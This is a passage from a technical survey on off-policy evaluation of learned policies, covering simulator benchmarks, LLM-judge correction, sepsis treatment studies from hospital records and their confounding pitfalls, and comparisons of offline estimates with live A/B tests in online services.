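| Share of random actions | True success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| 25% | 0.139 | 0.789 |
| 50% | 0.056 | 0.789 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.778 |

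All five policies would pass a deployment check that required an estimated success rate of 0.5, including one that acts at random and never succeeded in 72 real runs. Across the five-policy comparisons, every estimate was too high by about 0.3 or more, and no true value exceeded 0.25.

Part of the explanation may be how the method scores simulated runs. The main text describes adding up predicted rewards, but the algorithm in the appendix appears to score each run by its closest resemblance to states from successful runs. Such a score could rank agents well without matching their success rates. Training also repeated successful runs five times, because they made up only 3.5% to 12.5% of the logs, and this could make success look more common than it is.

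Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator to narrow down the agents, then testing the best ones and those that are hardest to tell apart in a small number of live runs. This is sensible because it reduces the number of live runs while still basing the deployment decision on live results.

### Correcting automatic judges with a few human labels

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates absolute values for a simpler problem, in which a language model gives one response to each prompt. The value is the average rating people give its responses. The developer has human ratings for *n* responses from an older model, and *N* unrated responses from the new model. Other language models can rate all of these responses cheaply, but their ratings are sometimes wrong.

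The estimate starts from the judges' average rating of the new model and adds a correction for their errors:

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g^*(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat g$ is the judges' rating, $g^*$ the human rating, $\tilde z_j$ a prompt with the new model's response, and $z_i$ a prompt with the older model's response. The formula has the same structure as a doubly robust estimator for a single decision, but the weights $w_i$ do not come from the probabilities of the texts. Developers often cannot obtain those probabilities, and the ratios between them are unusable for long responses.

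OTROPE instead converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then matches the new model's responses with the human-rated ones using *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. In the simplest form, each new response's weight of 1/*N* goes entirely to the most similar rated response. In practice, OTROPE smooths the matching so that several rated responses can share that weight.

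Suppose the judges rate short answers correctly on average but overrate long ones by 0.2. A fifth of the older model's answers are long, compared with half of the new model's. If the judges give the new model an average of 0.60, a correction based on the older model's average error of 0.04 would lower this to 0.56. If OTROPE matches long answers with long ones and short with short, it gives the correct value, 0.50.

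The estimate converges to the true value if the judges become accurate, even when the weights are poor. It also converges with inaccurate judges if the human-rated responses cover the kinds of response the new model gives and the judges make similar errors on similar texts. The second condition can fail when texts differ only slightly in wording. Liu and colleagues decided against a ready-made measure of meaning for their world model because it might treat two texts that differ only by a "not" as nearly the same.

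Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preferences between pairs of responses. They defined a model's value as its win rate against a set of opponents. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, one version of OTROPE had an average error of 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The doubly robust estimator's errors were 0.088 and 0.065. OTROPE's judges were all small models. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, had errors of 0.153 and 0.228 when used as the only judge, without any correction.

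OTROPE's advantage was less consistent in other tests. With only 800 human labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the judges combined by majority vote, OTROPE's error was 0.083 and the doubly robust estimator's was 0.091, a small difference given how much the results varied over ten repetitions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another dataset, OTROPE's error was about 0.1, which was the lowest of the methods compared but enough to make a model that wins 45% of its comparisons appear to win 55%. A deployment gate would need a confidence bound that covers such errors. The method also does not yet handle agents that take several turns.

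### From simulators to real deployments

An estimator's failure in a simulator is stronger evidence about how it will perform in real use than its success. If it overrates poor policies when the recorded state is complete and the environment never changes, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a warehouse. Success in the simulator may depend on those favourable conditions. Voloshin and colleagues note that human decision-makers often act on information missing from the log, a problem most simulated logs do not have.

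The researchers also choose the candidate policies. The deep benchmark mostly uses snapshots of policies at different stages of training, and the agent experiments add noise, so both include large differences in quality. A developer whose candidates all perform similarly should expect lower rank correlations.

Average error is also a poor measure of rare mistakes. Showing with 95% confidence that a gate's false acceptance rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent logs with no false acceptances. Simulators can easily generate that many logs, but the main benchmarks report accuracy and ranking instead. They also score only rewards, not costs.

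An owner can run such a test for their own case by fitting a simulator to their log, generating hundreds of artificial logs of the same size, and counting how often the gate approves policies that are bad in that simulator. For the cart, this would show whether 1,000 recorded runs are enough to check the collision limit. It would not show the effect of hot brakes, because a simulator fitted to a log without brake temperatures would leave out brake temperature too.

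## Hospital records: estimates that cannot be checked directly

Researchers who learn a treatment policy from some patients' hospital records estimate its value from other patients' records. They do not then run the policy and compare the result with the estimate, as they could in a simulator, so a badly wrong estimate can go unnoticed.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical design, which uses the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and divides each stay into four-hour steps. The state summarises 47 measurements and patient characteristics. The action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that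 raise blood pressure. The only reward comes at the end, +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The logging policy is the way the doctors actually treated these patients, and it is the only policy whose value the records show directly.

### Estimated probabilities and missing reasons

Doctors do not draw treatments from known probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate the logging policy. Analysts usually group similar patient states and count how often each treatment occurs in each group. One of Gottesman and colleagues' experiments used 750 states and 25 actions, which means estimating 18,750 probabilities from about 250,000 recorded steps, an average of about 13 steps each. The probabilities of the rarest treatments are estimated from the fewest records, but those treatments get the largest weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes off-policy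 estimates as critically dependent on how precisely analysts estimate these probabilities.

More records would reduce the counting errors, but they would not include reasons that nobody wrote down. Statisticians call it *unmeasured confounding* when an unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half are severely ill in a way that doctors can see only at the bedside. The drug lowers everyone's risk of death, and the doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

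| Condition (not recorded) | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Mild | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 36 (8%) |
| **All** | **500** | **182 (36.4%)** | **500** | **66 (13.2%)** |

The candidate policy never gives the drug. Half the recorded patients were untreated, so each of them gets a weight of 2, and each treated patient gets a weight of 0. The policy's estimated death rate is 13.2%, against 24.8% under the doctors. Its true death rate is 34%, because without the drug 60% of severe patients and 8% of mild ones would die. A gate that relied on this estimate would pass a policy that raises deaths by more than a third.

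None of the usual warning signs appears. The weights average exactly 1, the effective sample size is 500, and the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 16%. Fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator would also give 13.2%, because they use the same incomplete records. If the records included severity, an untreated severe case would have a weight of 10 and an untreated mild case a weight of 1.11, and the estimate would correctly be 34%.

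Analysts often check their estimate of the doctors' policy by using it to predict the doctors' own results. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports this check for 6,805 hospital stays, with a predicted death rate of 6.2%, the same as the actual rate. The check can reveal badly chosen states or a change in medical practice between two periods, but not whether a reason for the doctors' choices is missing from the records. In the example above, the doctors appear to treat half the patients at random. When an analyst evaluates that policy on the same records, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly the observed death rate of 24.8%, even though doctors who really treated at random would lose 28% of their patients.

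In a simulator, researchers can run a new policy and measure the error in its estimated value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with a simple sepsis simulator that had unobserved confounders. Normalised importance weights and a learned model both overestimated the value of a new policy, which did poorly when they ran it. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the same simulator and hid whether a patient was diabetic in a quarter of cases. The candidate policy's true value was −2.275, worse than the logging policy's −1.799, so an estimate half a point too high would have reversed the decision.

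Treatment can also look too good when the records omit the reasons for doctors' decisions. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that their learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time on average, and much less in the last ten hours. Part of the explanation is that families sometimes decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop life-prolonging treatment, and the data did not include those decisions. The records would then show patients dying after doctors withheld a drug, with no sign that the decision to let them die came first. Several versions of the algorithm gave similar recommendations, but they all learned from the same records, so their agreement is little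 reassurance.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, estimated how patients moved between states after each treatment, and solved the resulting model for the policy with the best 90-day survival. They estimated the policy's value with normalised importance weights, used the bootstrap for confidence intervals, and concluded that the value was on average reliably higher than the doctors'. In an independent set of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the policy's.

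The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example with hidden severity, 13.2% of patients whose treatment matched the "never treat" policy died, compared with 36.4% of the others, because the patients who matched tended to be less ill. Other sepsis studies used similar comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes one in which researchers plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses.

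Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the AI Clinician's estimated value. In most of their repetitions, a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors, which makes the AI Clinician's high score hard to trust.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the weights for a no-drug policy exclude everyone who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from this effect, because it recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

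In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues show that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-drug policy. But they also concede that the estimator can favour a policy because of which patients' treatment happened to match it. A policy that gives more of one drug and less of another will match its own unrepresentative group of patients. Komorowski and colleagues saw no indication that their policy favoured the least sick patients, but that is not enough for a deployment gate, because the relevant differences may be missing from the records.

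They offered two other pieces of evidence. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment, so the policy mostly avoided untried options. In the other 237 states, however, following the recommendation has a one-step weight of about 20 or more. They also simulated 2.5 million stays in their model under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. But a table of transition frequencies almost automatically reproduces the average outcome of the records it was built from, so the match is little evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

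The original paper defended the bootstrap as safe enough for healthcare, citing work by Hanna, Thomas and their colleagues. Bootstrap confidence intervals account for sampling error but not confounding. But Komorowski and colleagues never proposed to deploy the policy on this evidence, and in their reply they described it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

### Why withholding treatment can score well

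Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had already found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records therefore contain strong evidence that treatment often ends badly and almost none about what happens without it. That imbalance alone can lead the learning algorithm to favor minimal treatment.

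An evaluation should catch this, but the same gap in the records weakens it. The policy is deterministic, so only stays that match it at every step get any weight, as in the engine-replacement example. The average stay had 13 steps. Even if doctors chose the recommended treatment half the time at every step, only one in 8,192 stays of that length would match throughout. The only reward is survival at the end, so a partial match does not show whether the treatment worked.

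Gottesman and colleagues tested the estimators by splitting the records at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. The estimates from per-decision weights and the ordinary doubly robust estimator had a spread many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100. The learned policy seemed better than the doctors under the normalised doubly robust estimator, but that estimator used a learned model whose predictions were too optimistic. The apparent advantage disappeared with normalised weights and no model.

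They exposed the model's optimism with simple arithmetic. With a discount factor of 0.95, 13 steps and a death rate of *m*, a policy's value is approximately

$$0.95^{13}\times\big(100(1-m)-100m\big).$$

The doctors' death rate of 21% gives a policy value of about 30, which agrees with the estimates for the doctors' policy. A death rate of zero gives about 51. The model-based estimates for the learned policy ran from about 50 to 70, implying that nobody would die and that stays would become much shorter.

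The recommended treatments also depended heavily on how patients were grouped. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Where these policies disagree, at most one can be right, and the estimates were too imprecise to identify it.

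A better estimator is hard to validate on hospital records because the policy's true value is unknown. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, proposed an estimator with lower variance, but their tests on MIMIC-III could not show whether it was more accurate.

### When later measurements inform earlier decisions

In 2026, Shengpu Tang and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that most studies of this kind had matched treatments with the wrong measurements. According to Emory University, where Tang works, the team found this error in 80% of the sepsis treatment papers it examined, including its own earlier work.

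The fault comes from dividing a stay into fixed windows. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal by 11:00. The average pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 includes the drug's effect. If a researcher uses that average as the state in which the doctor chose the action, giving the drug, the data appear to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to someone whose pressure was nearly normal.

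A policy that learns from these pairs relies on measurements taken after the decision. The test records contain the same kind of pairs, so the policy has the same advance information there, and its estimated value can look excellent. But at 8:00 the average for the next four hours is not yet available at the bedside, so nobody can carry out the policy. Holding out more patients would not help, because the researcher prepares their records in the same way.

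Tang and colleagues measured the fault's effects in simulations based on clinical data. Policies with the fault recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. Moving the action index back by one step corrects the fault by pairing each treatment with the measurements that preceded it. Policies trained this way lowered simulated mortality by 8–10%. That figure is not a forecast for real patients, but the fault is a logical error whether or not the simulator is accurate.

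Lee and colleagues, including Tang, avoided the problem in their study of loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Their main windows run from 6:00 one morning to 6:00 the next, because doctors usually make treatment decisions on rounds just after 6:00. The researchers match each day's treatment with the measurements from the previous window.

Fixed windows cause a second problem even when the order is right, because real decisions happen at irregular times. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examines this in a navigation game and in a simulator of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* concludes that policies trained on regular intervals adapt poorly to irregular ones, and that standard evaluation cannot detect this if the test data use the same artificial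 schedule.

Shorter time steps follow events more closely but make evaluation harder. A three-day stay has 18 decisions with four-hour steps and 72 with one-hour steps, and the extra decisions make whole-trajectory weights far more uneven. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* found that steps of one or two hours gave the best overall results when the estimate of doctors' behaviour stayed fixed, though trends varied with the learning setup.

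### Recommending treatment only where doctors disagree

One way to get better-supported estimates is to change fewer decisions. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to treating dangerously low blood pressure. It identifies 19 "decision regions", groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated in different ways, using data from 15,653 intensive-care stays with 102,844 relevant time points. The learned policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and fluids with vasopressors in these regions, and follows the doctors' usual practice everywhere else.

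They learned three policies with different rewards and evaluated them on held-out patients with normalised importance weights.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Reward for blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Reward for lower predicted mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Reward for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

Earlier attempts with the same database had effective sample sizes of a few hundred patients or fewer. The restriction therefore dealt well with poor overlap, but not with confounding. It could even make confounding worse, because the method looks for patients who seem alike but received different treatment. Sometimes their treatment differed only because doctors had different habits, which is ideal for a comparison, but sometimes the doctors had noticed something that the 123 recorded variables missed. The example with hidden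 severity was confounded in this way even though its effective sample size was half its records.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that promising estimates do not show that a policy is effective or even safe. Their design is meant to let doctors inspect every recommendation, which is feasible with 19 regions. Inspection raised questions that the estimated values had not. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the policies recommended no treatment, perhaps because patients there had often died regardless of treatment. In two other regions, the policies recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses, which may have made their doctors hesitate.

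Lee and colleagues went further in the same direction, with a diuretic policy that left the decision to doctors in 36 of 60 patient states, recommended the majority's choice in 22, and departed from common practice in only two. Among patients who passed through those two states, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2% under the policy, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. They calculated the interval from 1,000 bootstrap samples of patients from a later year than the training data. The work is careful by the field's standards, with four estimators and a properly separate test set. But the interval still depends on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

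### VentPilot and other studies from 2026

The *Journal of Intensive Care* published a study of VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, on 1 October 2026. Its developers trained it on the records of 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. In a weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

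Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody assigned these patients to care guided by VentPilot. Doctors' decisions may match an algorithm's more often in patients who are easier to manage, and weighting can adjust only for recorded differences. The developers also used fitted Q evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over the doctors. That separate result is on the scale of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the figure of 5.0 days.

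A study of steroid doses for sepsis shows why the doctors' own value is worth checking. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used fitted Q evaluation to compare a learned policy with the doctors who treated 3,070 patients. They estimated the policy's value at 1.94 (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96) and the doctors' at 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87).

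Survival earned a reward of 1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average return from survival alone was about 0.23. The study also describes daily rewards for improvement, worth at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Even if every patient had earned the maximum for all seven days, the doctors' value would have been only about 1.3. Either the published values are on a different scale from the stated rewards, or the method overestimated the doctors' value by at least 0.5, which is five times the difference between the two policies. On the stated scale, the intervals are also suspiciously narrow, since the doctors' reported margin is 0.025 and an average of survival rewards over all 3,070 patients would have a margin of about 0.034.

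Other recent studies follow the same retrospective design. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* used normalised weights and doubly robust estimates, and its anaesthetic policy scored higher than the doctors' decisions on both. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, developed a constrained policy for sedating elderly burn patients. They report no violations of its safety limits, compared with 4.2% for an unconstrained policy, and a drop from 27.0% to 18.4% in the share of patients who start vasopressors. These results are predictions from old records, which they present as a basis for designing prospective trials.

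### Studies that follow new patients

None of the learned policies described above appears to have been tested in a trial that assigned patients to it. VentPilot's developers call for further clinical evaluation. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for an international study of another ventilation system. The study follows new patients but does not let the system control their treatment. It mainly measures the share of time that the doctors' settings match the system's recommendations. This can show whether the system works with live hospital data, but a high score would not show that its advice is beneficial, because a system that copied the doctors perfectly would get the highest possible score without improving treatment.

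Most of these systems would give advice, which doctors may or may not follow. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how critical care physicians responded to AI advice on sepsis cases. It compared how often they chose the treatment that experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always agreeing with the AI. An estimate of J(π) normally assumes that the policy makes every decision. If doctors follow only some of the advice, patients are treated according to a mixture of the policy's decisions and the doctors' own, and the value of that mixture can be quite different.

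For some automated treatments, randomised trials are already possible. In August 2026, HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* reported a trial that randomly assigned 300 patients at four US hospitals to have their oxygen adjusted by staff or by an automated device. Patients with the device spent 85% of their time in the target range, compared with 63% for the others. The outcome was oxygen level, not survival, and a device that reacts continuously to one measurement has an easier task than a sepsis policy whose results may take weeks to appear.

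Random assignment removes the confounding that could not be detected with any estimator in the earlier example. If the 1,000 patients had been randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, each group would have contained about the same share of severe cases. The death rates would have been about 22% with the drug and 34% without it, even though nobody had recorded how ill the patients were.

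## Estimates compared with live tests in online services

Online services can predict a new policy's value from old records, then test the prediction by running the policy on randomly chosen users. Hospitals mostly cannot do this. In an *A/B test*, a shop or video app gives the new policy to one random group and keeps the current policy for another, usually for several weeks. The measured gain is the difference between the groups' average clicks or sales.

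Online services normally estimate a policy's value before testing it live, because a live test can need millions of users to detect a small effect, and some of them may get a worse service during the test. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as a funnel, in which estimates remove most candidates and only the rest go on to a live test.

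Most of these estimates treat each page or banner as a separate decision with an immediate reward. The weights then don't multiply over a run, so the problem is much easier than evaluating a policy over a cart's 20 moves or a hospital stay. But even one decision can have very many possible actions. A banner that shows six of 100 products in order has about 858 billion possible versions, and the old and new policies may give the same version very different probabilities.

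### Criteo's 39 live tests

In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of estimates with live tests, using 39 tests at the advertising company Criteo. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations, with a reward based on clicks. For each test, they estimated the new policy's gain from the control group's records and compared it with the gain in the live test.

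Uncapped weights varied too much to support any decision, so the researchers had to cap them and accept some bias. They usually wanted to detect gains of about 1%. In one test they examined closely, the cap had to be below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee low enough bias.

That guarantee is very cautious because it allows for the largest possible reward on everything the cap removes. Some bias is still likely. The cap mostly affects recommendations that the new policy makes far more often than the old one, and designers usually favor them because they expect them to do better.

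Normalising the capped weights helps if the recommendations affected by the cap earn about as much as the others. Gilotte and colleagues also developed two refinements. One normalises separately within groups of situations that have similar predicted rewards. The other makes a separate correction for each situation, by drawing sample recommendations from the new policy and calculating how much of their weight remains after capping. The table shows the results with a cap of 100.

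| Estimator | Correlation with live gains | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped, normalised overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Capped, normalised within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Capped, corrected for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Plain capping always underestimated the new policy, so it missed most of the improvements. Its correlation is also very uncertain (±0.35). The best estimator missed only 16% of improvements, which makes it a useful filter. It would be a poor basis for deploying policies without a live test, because 44% of the policies it favoured were equal to or worse than the current one.

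Two features of the study probably made the estimates look better than they would in normal use. The records came from the same weeks as the live results, so users' behaviour had no time to change. Criteo had also already judged all 39 policies worth testing, so the study doesn't show how well the estimators would work on weaker candidates. But the live results contain random error too, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect estimator.

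### How an estimate can reject a better policy

Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which the normalised estimate ranks a better policy as worse. The new policy shows more bargains to registered customers, who already bring in much more than unknown visitors.

| | Registered customers | Unknown visitors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Reward under the current policy | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
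| Reward under the new policy | 12 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Weight left after capping | 70% | 100% | 97% |

The policy changes its recommendations only for registered customers, so only their weights reach the cap. The normalised estimate is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.7\times12+0.9\times1\times1}{0.1\times0.7+0.9\times1}=\frac{1.74}{0.97}\approx1.8 .$$

This estimate is below the current policy's 1.9, so the new policy would fail a gate even though it is really worth 2.1. The capped weights make registered customers count as 7.2% of users instead of 10%, which lowers the estimate by more than the higher reward per registered customer raises it. More data would not correct the error, but normalising within each group would, because it gives the right rewards of 12 and 1, which the analyst can then combine in the true proportions. Several of Criteo's real tests involved similar changes, which helps explain why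 the more local corrections did better.

### Which mistake costs more

Gilotte and colleagues argue that, for a company that keeps improving its system, rejecting a good policy is much worse than sending a bad one to a live test. The harm from a bad policy stops when the test ends, but the loss from never testing a good one lasts.

Suppose a live test lasts three weeks and involves a tenth of users. Testing a policy that earns 2% less than the current one would then cost the company 0.6% of a week's revenue. Rejecting a policy that would have earned 1% more for a year would cost 52% of a week's revenue. If these are the only two possibilities, the company should run the test whenever the chance of an improvement is above about 1%.

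This argument depends on a live test between the estimate and full deployment. If a policy that passes the gate goes straight into permanent use, a false acceptance can do as much harm as a false refusal, or more. A false acceptance is also the worse error when even a short trial can do serious or irreversible harm, as with the cart's collisions or a software agent that submits a real form. If the harm from a bad policy were ten times the benefit from a good one, the company would need to be about 91% sure of an improvement before running even a trial.

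Refusals also do less harm when the designer can collect more data and try again. When a company can run only a few live tests, each bad candidate it tests may take the place of a good one. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortage in large advertising systems, where companies use offline estimates to choose which candidates to test live.

### Microsoft's customer-support gate

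Sajeev, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot*, describe a gate that Microsoft used for its support chatbot. When a user typed a problem such as "i lost my email", the policy could open a solution, ask a yes-or-no question, offer a short list of topics or say that it had not understood. The team wanted one policy to eventually manage whole conversations, but this would have needed far more data, so they started with separate decisions.

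The logging policy chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities, so the team could evaluate new policies with normalised weights. The rewards were based on users' answers to a survey question about whether their problem was solved, and on whether the chatbot avoided passing them to a human agent. A new policy went to a live test only if its estimated reward was higher than the logging policy's and the estimate had low variance. The variance requirement serves a similar purpose to a confidence bound, but the paper gives no numerical threshold for it. The result of the live test then determined whether the policy went into general use.

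In its first live test, the new type of policy raised the share of survey answers reporting a solved problem by 12.45% relative to the previous policy. The paper reports no live results for policies rejected before testing, so it doesn't show how many of them were good.

The live tests also measured outcomes that the offline estimate left out. A later version, also trained to reduce requests for human agents, increased reported solutions by 4.66% and cut those requests by 2.29%. But it reduced "self-help success" by 1.72%. This measure counts sessions in which the user received an answer, didn't ask for a human agent and didn't say the answer was unhelpful. A check of only solved problems and requests for human agents could have missed this decline.

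Another part of the chatbot suggested help topics in the Windows settings menu, using a policy that updated itself from recent clicks and survey answers. The policy had no formal offline evaluation. After a successful live test, Microsoft deployed it to all users except a small share of traffic, which kept the old suggestions for comparison. Over time, the new policy began to solve problems at a lower rate than the old one, and the team redesigned its scoring. A policy that keeps learning can differ from the version that passed the test, so it still needs to be checked after deployment.

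### Newer comparisons with live results

*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) uses a week of data from a live test with over 40 million users of a short-video platform. On the main feed, daily estimates for the new policy correlated with daily live results at 0.91 for explicit signals such as likes, but at only 0.17 for implicit signals such as watching a video to the end. On a second feed of related videos, the correlations were 0.49 for explicit signals and 0.88 for implicit ones.

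The researchers suggest that the result for viewing on the main feed was weak because their method assumes that the reward from one video doesn't depend on the others, when in fact users leave the main feed when they click on a video. The correlations also compare days instead of policies, so they measure how well the estimates followed daily changes, not how well they identified the better policy.

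In another check, the estimates correctly showed an improvement in all 20 combinations of five days and four reward signals. But the researchers had selected only cases where the live test showed a clear improvement, so a method that always predicted improvement would also have scored 20 out of 20. The check therefore couldn't measure how often the estimates would show an improvement when there was none.

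Malmir and colleagues use logs from an advertising system at Meta, which are harder to work with. Auctions, filters and business rules all influence which advertisement a user sees, and the system doesn't record the probability of showing each one. The researchers therefore train a model to predict clicks, let each candidate policy choose advertisements for the logged users, and average the predicted clicks for those choices.

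The click model is least reliable for advertisements that the current system rarely shows. One method for improving it there trains a classifier to estimate which policy each pairing of a user and an advertisement came from. If the classifier gives the current policy a probability of 10% and a candidate policy 30%, the pairing is about three times as common under the candidate. The click model then gives more weight to pairings that are common under the candidates. Another version adds a doubly robust correction that uses the ratios of the classifier's probabilities as weights.

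The researchers compared the estimates with live click rates for the current policy and five candidates. Across 50 random subsamples of the data, the corrected version picked the best candidate 44% of the time, against 20% for a random choice. It had succeeded 90% to 99% of the time in a simulator, but the simulated candidates' values were set about 5% apart, while the live candidates were nearly tied.

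The corrected click model's estimates of click rates were off by about 2% on average, more than the 1% gain Criteo's researchers wanted to detect. Without the correction, the click model had an average error of almost 12%, compared with about 4% for importance weights, but it picked the best candidate more often (40% against 24%). Its errors were probably similar for all the candidates, so they affected the ranking less.

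The researchers also propose a rule for deciding when to skip the live test. For each candidate *j*, let $\mu_j$ be the share of its pairings that are rare in the log. With enough data and accurate models, the company can trust the offline choice if

$$2R_{\max}\max_j\mu_j\le\Delta,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and Δ is the loss the company will accept from choosing the wrong candidate. For clicks, $R_{\max}$ is 1. Even in the simulations with the best overlap, the average share was about 12%, which gives a possible loss of 24 clicks per 100 advertisements. The actual loss there was close to zero. To guarantee a loss of at most one click per 1,000 advertisements, the share would have to be 0.05% or less, so the rule would send almost every realistic set of candidates to a live test. That is a safe default, but it saves few tests.

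### When a live test makes more mistakes

An offline comparison can sometimes identify the better policy more reliably than a live test. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) simulated both using real viewing data from a video app. The data covered every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, so the researchers knew which recommendation algorithm was better. For two fairly similar algorithms, averages from a simulated live test were higher for the worse one in 27.49% of 10,000 trials. An offline comparison using only one algorithm's data favoured the worse one in 9.05%.

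The reason lies in the variance of a difference between two estimates:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_B-\hat J_A)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat J_A,\hat J_B).$$

In a live test, the two groups contain different users, so the covariance between their estimates is zero and the variances add. An offline comparison uses the same records for both estimates. If those records happen to include unusually enthusiastic viewers, both estimates are too high, and much of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

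The same thing happens with a cart that makes a single move. Suppose the owner compares *p* = 0.2 with *p* = 0.3, where the true gain is 0.1. In a live test with 100 runs of each policy, the difference has a standard error of 0.061, and the worse policy comes out ahead about 5% of the time. Suppose the owner instead estimates both values from the same 100 recorded runs at *p* = 0.2. The estimate for *p* = 0.3 is less precise than in the live test, with a standard error of 0.085 instead of 0.046. But a log with many fast moves raises both estimates, so the standard error of the difference is only 0.045. The owner makes the wrong choice about 1.3% of the time, with half as many runs.

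The advantage disappears when the policies differ greatly. If the candidate has *p* = 0.8, the offline comparison has a standard error of 0.27, against 0.057 for the live test, because large importance weights add more variance than the shared errors remove.

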